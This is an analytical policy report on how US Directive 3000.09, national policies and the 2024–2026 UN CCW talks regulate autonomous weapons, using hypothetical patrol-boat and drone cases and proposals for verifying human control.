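### Three cases

A sailor ashore steers a teleoperated armed boat, aims its gun and fires it. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive covers armed platforms that people operate remotely, and Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as an example of semi-autonomous weapons. The boat therefore needs tests, trained operators and a legal review, but no senior review unless its gun also has a mode for choosing targets.

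The directive may not apply if the boat is itself the weapon, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. That exclusion would probably cover a boat full of explosives that a sailor steers remotely into a dock, or a fibre-optic drone that a pilot flies into a truck. It makes sense if the main worry is software choosing targets, but it does not address the risk that operators are tired or mistaken.

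A pilot marks a truck for a drone with terminal guidance, the link fails, and the drone flies itself for the last 40 seconds. The drone is a semi-autonomous weapon because the pilot chose the truck, so it needs no senior review. The same is true of a drone that flies for four hours to coordinates its planners entered, because the directive sets no limit on the time between choosing a target and hitting it.

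A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request new instructions from the operator. This indirectly limits a drone that has lost its link, because it can't request instructions and would have to break off.

The classification could change if the drone can switch to another truck after losing sight of the first. If the pilot selected a particular convoy, the second truck might belong to the same "specific target group". If it doesn't, the software has selected a target by itself, and the drone needs both reviews.

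A boat that selects its own targets may need review, depending on what its gun protects, what the gun shoots at and whether anyone can stop it.

| What the gun does | Can an operator stop it? | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at craft attacking the boat itself | Yes | No |
| Fires at craft in a sudden or massed attack on a staffed naval base | Yes | No |
| Fires at swimmers | Yes | Yes, because people are not materiel |
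| Hunts enemy craft along a coast | Yes | Yes, because this is not defence |
| Any of the above | No | Yes |

The patrol boat outside the harbour would usually belong in one of the first two rows. Because an operator is watching, its gun could select approaching craft and fire at them without the under secretaries reviewing the design. But the operator has only about 18 seconds left to act if the radar detects a fast boat at 1 kilometre, and no time if it detects the boat at 500 metres.

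Under the directive's definition, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." An official could reasonably refuse to call the gun supervised if its radar gives only 500 metres of warning. But the directive does not require anyone to calculate how long the operator has to stop the gun, so a programme office could call it supervised because its console has a stop button.

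There is a good argument for exempting urgent defence from review. Navies have used automated guns against missiles for decades, and a three-person review in Washington would add little to what they already know. The argument is weaker for a new model, and for a boat whose radar also picks up fishing vessels.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI for national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The directive had previously gone a decade between major revisions.

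No revised version was publicly known by early December, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 text is the latest known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without announcing it. If it did issue an update, it would have had to explain the changes to the defence committees, but not to the public.

The memorandum contains conflicting signs of what the update might change. It criticises "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean fewer reviews or shorter tests. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action.

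That definition requires someone to monitor outcomes, which means finding out what the weapon hit. This is impossible with a drone that sends nothing back, like the Russian V2U, unless another aircraft is watching. If the Pentagon applied the definition strictly to each weapon in flight, it could not field a drone that used AI to find targets and had no communications link. It could also read the definition loosely and count a damage assessment the next day as monitoring.

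A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including mistakes that begin with software recommending a target, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has its own staff for preventing civilian harm. He also asked whether enemies might deliberately cause an accident, for example by tricking an American weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally closes its bases to US forces.

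Gallego's questions have practical importance because of the friendly-fire losses of 2026 and the cut in Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. They do not cover how long an operator has to decide or how many vehicles one person may supervise, so a reply that answered them all could still have revealed little about the quality of supervision.

Just Security argues that the directive needs clearer definitions, not a complete rewrite. Besides the problem of a tank formation that scatters, it discusses weapons that can already act alone but that armed forces, by policy, operate only semi-autonomously. Such a weapon's exemption under the directive depends on whether its makers intend it to act autonomously in any mode. A programme office could describe the same software as an unused feature or as an autonomous mode. Requiring a physical or software lock that only an official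 outside the unit could remove would make that distinction easier to check.

Just Security's other concern is that the directive regulates individual weapons, while AI is increasingly used earlier in the process, to assemble intelligence and suggest courses of action. For example, the directive's rules about weapons that choose targets would not have stopped the strike on the Minab school, because people had approved the site. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and that probably exempts targeting software such as Maven.

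The memorandum also bears on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused in February to remove its restriction on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, one of several subjects on which they clashed. Without naming Anthropic, the memorandum sets out the government's position that no company should be able to block or disable AI on which the armed forces depend. It directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The disagreement is partly about who sets the limit, because the directive allows some weapons that Anthropic's terms ruled out. The memorandum gave the government more power over its suppliers but did not change which weapons the directive allows.

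### Britain, China and Ukraine

In September 2026, the British defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that work was continuing on how to regulate and classify uncrewed surface vessels, according to *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026). He added that the Royal Navy already operates all its autonomous maritime systems under the Defence Maritime Regulations, which cover health, safety and the environment.

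These regulations apply whether or not a vessel is armed, while Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms. In 2025, an American uncrewed boat capsized the boat towing it off California. The regulations would cover the same accident involving a British uncrewed boat, but the directive did not cover the American one if the boat carried no weapon. Safety regulations about collisions do not establish who should approve a target, however. The Ministry of Defence addresses that in a separate policy from 2022, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate". Pollard's answer gave no date for finishing the work on vessels.

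China has described its position mainly to other governments. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control for their whole task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing that any armed force is known to use. It would allow a patrol boat that chose its own targets, as long as the boat had a stop command. The paper is weak evidence of what Chinese commanders require of their own operators, because its purpose was to influence a treaty.

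Ukraine's stated rule is stricter than the American directive, which would allow an attack by a drone with no link to an operator if senior officials had approved the weapon. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits such attacks, like the one reported near Bakhmut. But only one engineer has spoken publicly about the Bakhmut attack, so the ministry would probably find it hard to detect a unit that broke the rule.

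### What the American standard measures

The directive is strongest on design, testing and training. It requires training in the limits of a weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions, training that the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked. It also requires displays that trained operators can easily understand, unlike the large screens on the *Vincennes*. Its definition of failure includes human error and poor interaction between people and machines, as well as faulty code.

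It has much less to offer on how people perform once the weapon is in use.

| What affects supervision | What the directive requires | Figure it does not ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Attacks stay within the time and area the commander intended | Seconds or minutes the operator has |
| Workload and fatigue | Readable controls and trained operators | Vehicles per operator; hours on watch |
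| Noticing the software's mistakes | Training in what the software cannot do | Share of planted errors that crews catch |
| Influence over targets | Operators exercise "appropriate" judgment | Share of proposed targets that people refuse |

The Pentagon may collect some of these figures anyway. The directive requires Pentagon testing officials to set standards for evaluation and for collecting data after fielding, and those standards could include how often crews catch errors. But a programme could comply with the directive's text without collecting these figures.

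Staffing is the most obvious gap in the rules. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to give the services instructions on robotics careers by 4 December, as part of setting up a new command for uncrewed systems. Specialist careers should produce better-trained operators, but they do not determine how many boats each operator watches or whether anyone takes over after half an hour.

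The directive also relies heavily on intent, defining an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend" to target. This clearly covers a Patriot that fires by itself. It less clearly covers the *Vincennes*, whose captain meant to shoot down the aircraft on his screen but had misidentified it. Many of the deaths in the official investigations came from this kind of mistake, which testing whether a weapon does what its operator wants would not reveal.

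The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to fill some of these gaps in its draft defence bill in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put the existing review process into law and require systems to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators would then have the kind of evidence that is missing for the Kargu-2 in Libya, and air defence crews would have a place to report near misses.

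The draft would also require systems to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene in or end an attack. These requirements would be hard to apply literally to a drone with no communications link, or to many ordinary homing missiles.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the draft to the Anthropic dispute, but the word "ban" overstates the draft's rule on conventional weapons. The draft would forbid lethal force by autonomous systems only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which repeats the directive's undefined standard. Its ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is much firmer.

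None of this was law by early December. The versions of the bill that the House and Senate released on 8 December still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels", so Congress may soon regulate what these ships must do by themselves as well as how they use force.

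### The case for a flexible standard

In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. The evidence supports this. A rule requiring 30 seconds of review would stop the Phalanx from shooting down a missile 20 seconds away, yet the drone crew at Uruzgan, who watched civilians for more than three hours, would have met it.

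A fixed staffing rule would have similar problems. One operator per boat is wasteful for slow patrols in empty water and may be too few in a harbour under attack.

Override rates are even harder to use as a standard, because very different reviews can produce almost the same rate. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 proposed targets and mistakenly reject 5 percent of the valid ones.

| | Team A | Team B |
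|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets among the 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong targets the team refuses | 10 | 20 |
| Good targets the team refuses | 49 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 1.1% | 8.6% |

Team B refuses slightly more targets, but the share of errors in its approved list is eight times as high. A commander required to meet a minimum override rate could also do so by refusing targets at random. The rate is useful only when someone knows which targets were wrong, either because testers planted them or because investigators checked the strikes afterwards.

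These are good reasons not to set one number in a directive that covers everything from ship defences to armed drones, but weaker reasons for letting each programme avoid numbers altogether. The officials who approve a weapon for fielding already have to verify that its controls and training allow appropriate judgment. They could ask the programme to state how long its operators will have, how many vehicles each will supervise and what share of planted errors they caught in tests. For the patrol boat, the answers might be 18 seconds, four boats and half the errors. The officials could still decide that this was appropriate for a closed harbour at night but not for a busy strait. A later inquiry could then check whether the boat's crews had worked under those conditions.

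Independent people need to run such tests. The Senate draft would assign them to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds in the same year.

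## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

A national directive binds only the issuing country's forces, and its government can change it at any time. For more than a decade, diplomats in Geneva have been trying to agree on international rules on autonomous weapons. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

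In 2023, the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", according to the United Nations (2025). They left open whether the instrument would be a binding treaty, a political declaration or something in between. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" of wording that most governments seemed able to accept.

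### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A weapon still counts if a person has set the target's parameters. The patrol boat's gun would therefore count if it fired by itself at fast craft, even if a commander had chosen the speed that triggers it.

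The draft would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, such as inherently indiscriminate ones. For other weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", meaning that the circumstances determine how much control people need and when. It allows people to exercise control before a weapon selects and attacks a target. In an earlier consultation, in den Bosch had asked whether control beforehand is sometimes enough or whether people always need direct control during selection and attack, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

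| Stage | What the draft asks of states | What this could mean for the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Legal review, realistic tests, training, and limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks | The gun may fire only in the closed zone, until dawn, at fast inbound craft, and only a few times |
| During | A responsible chain of command; no significant change to the mission by the software alone; a timely off switch "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism | An officer answers for the gun, which cannot enlarge its own zone |
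| After | Internal investigation and reporting of possible violations | The navy investigates if the gun hits a fishing boat |

The draft requires the investigation ("must") but only recommends most of the other measures ("should"). Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026) that some observers objected to this in January.

The "and/or" is also a large concession, because a drone that nobody can call back could comply by destroying itself when its time ran out, regardless of what it had attacked.

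States should also prevent automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft does not explain how. Training, the obvious method, only partly helped Skitka's students, so a government could train its crews and claim to have complied while much of the bias remained.

### The experts' report of 4 September

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. American diplomats particularly welcomed the agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon, which they said the group had long been unable to reach.

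In another United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told the experts that this description depends on what a weapon "is capable of" doing, not on what its designers intended. This is broader than the US directive's test, which depends on the designers' intentions. A drone with an unused self-targeting mode could fit the report's description even if its crews always chose the targets.

In den Bosch's explanation implies an exception for a specific group of targets that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. Neither his explanation nor the Pentagon's similar rule makes clear what happens if the formation scatters.

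The wording on control also changed. In March, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In September, several delegations described the agreed concepts as "control and human judgment". In this phrase, "human" describes only "judgment", which may have resolved the American objection.

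Brazil regretted that the report no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, and that the prohibitions were weaker. Brazil said every earlier version had mentioned all three, but the December draft uses none of those words, so either a later draft restored them or Brazil was mistaken. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

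France listed two other gaps, both about software: legal reviews of modified weapons, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. The United States agreed that the group had needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications. Until the group settles this, a government could review a weapon once and then change how the weapon recognises targets without breaching anything in the report.

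### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The parties met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporters of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiations, so the number of firm supporters may be lower.

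Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives this account of how the proposal shrank:

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
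| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Magnus Løvold names Russia as the country that held out over the word, but he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of the bargaining took place behind closed doors.

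The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and governments will not decide until then whether it is binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The change of verb probably matters less than the campaigners' anger suggests, because even a mandate to negotiate would not have forced Russia to accept a protocol. Adopting one would also have required consensus. The loss of an agreed goal is more serious. Delegates may spend two years arguing over wording without knowing whether they are writing law, and a government may oppose wording in a possible treaty that it would have accepted in guidelines.

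### What the governments want

Austria argues that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, and that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. New Zealand wants a binding instrument that bans some of these weapons and regulates the rest. Brazil wants a new protocol and has rejected another round of open-ended discussion.

The ICRC (2026) would add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would restrict the others to objectives that are military "by nature". A warship qualifies, but a house occupied by soldiers does not, because only its use makes it military. The restriction could prevent the patrol boat's gun from firing by itself at a civilian speedboat packed with explosives, one of the attacks a harbour most needs to stop.

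In September, the United States asked for time, probably several years with more meetings each year, to work out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and what measures states should take to comply. It also proposed that governments voluntarily exchange information about their practice. According to Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions at the November conference.

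Russia holds that existing law already applies in full and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. It also calls human control important and accepts the term, which the United States rejected, as long as each state can decide what form that control takes.

Singapore also hopes for binding rules but has warned that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. That is a good argument for staying in the CCW despite the veto. Løvold concludes instead that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. They could probably agree on stricter rules there, but the United States and Russia would be free to ignore them.

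### Approving each attack, or limiting the weapon in advance

Some participants want people to always keep control over the functions that select and attack targets. The strictest form of this requirement would have a person approve every attack. The argument for it is partly that a machine should not decide to kill someone, however accurate it is. Having a person approve an attack after glancing at a blurred image does not meet this moral objection.

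How well approval prevents mistakes depends on how much time and information the operator has. The patrol boat's operator would have only seconds to approve a shot at a fast boat, and sometimes no time at all. A strict approval rule would also prohibit the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, which usually endangers only a missile.

The other approach is to limit the weapon beforehand. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* says the experts had already called for limits on targets, duration and scope in 2023. Suppose a group of armed drones searches for targets along a road that 500 civilian vehicles use each day. The table shows how many of those vehicles the drones would attack by mistake if the software misidentifies 1 percent of them in normal conditions and 20 percent in snow.

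| Safeguard | 1% misidentified | 20% misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100 |
| A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes | 2.5 | 50 |
| One hour of hunting, when 5 civilian vehicles pass | 0.05 | 1 |
| No more than two attacks a day | At most 2 | At most 2 |

The time limit does best in the table, but it depends on an accurate forecast. If 300 refugee cars fill the road during that hour, the drones attack 3 of them on a clear day and 60 in snow. The cap limits the number of attacks even if the forecast and the software are wrong, though it would also stop the drones after two hits on the right targets. A reviewer does worse but might notice the refugees and stop the hunt.

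Tight limits on the number, area and duration of attacks therefore give more control than a hurried approval. The December draft sets no figures for them, so a commander could authorise a thousand attacks across a whole province over a month and still have set all three limits.

### Whether existing law is enough

Existing law already applies to people who act carelessly. The UN mission's war-crime finding on the Minab strike did not depend on a treaty on autonomous weapons, and a new treaty might not have covered the strike, because people approved the target.

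Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody could reasonably have foreseen the mistake. The December draft notes that the law places obligations on states and people, "not on machines". If a commander took every sensible precaution and the software still attacked an ambulance, perhaps no individual broke the law. One delegation argued in a United Nations session that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible, but a treaty could not make the commander guilty of a mistake they could not have foreseen. The treaty could require the state to test the software better, and hold the state responsible if it did not.

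Existing law also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Ukraine's reported ban on unsupervised drone attacks is stricter than the US directive, although both governments accept the same basic rules on protecting civilians. This difference supports Austria's worry about a patchwork of national policies, but a treaty that required only "context-appropriate" control would still allow both policies.

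The American request for years of work on how the law applies is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law is already clear enough, though a government can consistently want clearer guidance without wanting new prohibitions. Varella reports that Pakistan has suggested asking whether the proposed safeguards address present-day problems, which is a more useful question than whether a phrase already appears in the law.

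Russia claims that autonomous weapons will reduce harm. They might, if they recognise civilians better than frightened soldiers do. Russia gave no figures for this in its September statement, and its V2U drones that have no modem send back no data that could be used to produce them.

### Token supervision, tracking and tracing

A rule requiring human control could make matters worse if governments satisfied it by having a person merely click "approve". The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was exercising that kind of control. Stop Killer Robots calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. A vaguely worded treaty could also give legal approval to the weak control that Bode and Watts describe in air defence.

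The requirement is still needed, because without it weapons could operate with no supervisor at all. It would work better if it defined control by what control achieves. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers then at Delft University of Technology, attempted such a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a fishing boat strays into the closed zone, the gun should not fire, whether it is software or a sailor that recognises the boat.

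The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and its possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects, so naming an officer on an order does not by itself satisfy the condition.

Judging the cases by these conditions gives different results from a rule requiring human approval. A one-way drone without a communications link fails the tracking condition for anything that changes after launch, even though a person chose its target. A gun that fired by itself but reliably avoided hitting civilian boats would meet that condition better. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved the target without knowing that the software could misclassify aircraft, although other people did know.

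That case also shows a problem with tracing, since an engineer who knew about the flaw years earlier might count as the person who understands the system, even though that knowledge would do little to protect the aircraft. The problem with tracking is that the people deploying a weapon may have bad reasons. If developers told the V2U to attack civilian vehicles, a drone that did so would be doing exactly what they wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, so a treaty would have to specify which ones count. The most natural choice would be the protections in existing law.

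Neither condition has a threshold, but engineers could test for tracking. They could stage the same approach to the harbour twice, once with a swimmer in tow, and record whether anyone or anything stopped the gun from firing.

### How anyone could check

A boat that a sailor steers from shore can have the same hull, cameras, computer and gun as one that chooses its own targets. A technician can turn one into the other overnight by loading new software. The CCW has no inspectors, and the December draft leaves investigations to each state's own "internal mechanisms".

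A drone with no radio or cable link cannot have been supervised in flight, and one with no computer capable of recognising objects cannot have picked out its own target from a camera picture. If a drone has both, its hardware does little to show whether a person or the computer chose the target, which is why wreckage could not settle how the Kargu-2 operated in Libya. Radio traffic is similarly limited as evidence. An hour without transmissions shows that a boat was not under video control during that time, but the presence of a video signal does not rule out that the boat was choosing its own targets.

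Inspectors could visit a sample of boats. If 10 of a navy's 200 boats carried forbidden software, inspecting 20 at random would give about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But with a day's notice, the navy could replace the software on all ten, and inspectors would then find none.

A cryptographic fingerprint could make such visits more useful. It is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. Inspectors could record the fingerprint of the version that the navy's lawyers had reviewed and compare it with the fingerprint of the software they later found on a boat. They would not need to read the source code. This might reassure Turkey, which insisted in September that the report should not require states to share source code. But a match would not prove that the software behaved as its owner claimed, and the navy could install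 another version after the visit.

A useful log would show when the link was working, what the software proposed, which images the operator had open, and when the order to fire arrived. A navy could make later tampering detectable by depositing a cryptographic hash of each day's log with a neutral body, which would not reveal the contents. The navy could still enter false data on the day itself. One-way drones destroy their own logs, leaving only the control station's records, which end when the link is lost.

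Some rules would be much easier to check than others:

| Rule | Evidence outsiders might get | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Logs, if the state hands them over | How carefully the person looked |
| Attacks stay within a set area and time | Place and time of each strike | What the limits were, unless someone deposited them beforehand |
| Someone can stop the weapon | A link found in the wreckage | Whether anyone was watching |
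| Software does not target people | Casualties | Whether software or a person chose them |

Limits on area and time also have an advantage here, because satellites and witnesses can often establish where and when a strike happened. A commander would have to file the limits under seal before the operation, so that nobody could redraw the zone afterwards to fit the strikes.

Armed forces could avoid the need for foreign inspectors by publishing the hours their systems ran, how often operators took over, and how many attacks hit the wrong target. American regulators require companies that deploy autonomous vehicles on public roads to report crashes, a civilian precedent described in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026). Discussions reported in heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* also raised the hope of a shared database of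 incidents with military AI.

The comparison with cars has limits. A company that hides a crash in San Francisco risks exposure through witnesses, a police report or perhaps a lawsuit, but the only witnesses to a mistaken strike behind enemy lines may be people whom the attacker can dismiss as propagandists. An enemy could also use detailed figures to learn when jamming works. Governments could reduce that risk by publishing totals months later, or by sharing them confidentially first. The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposed in September could start with such figures, without waiting for the experts to finish in 2028.
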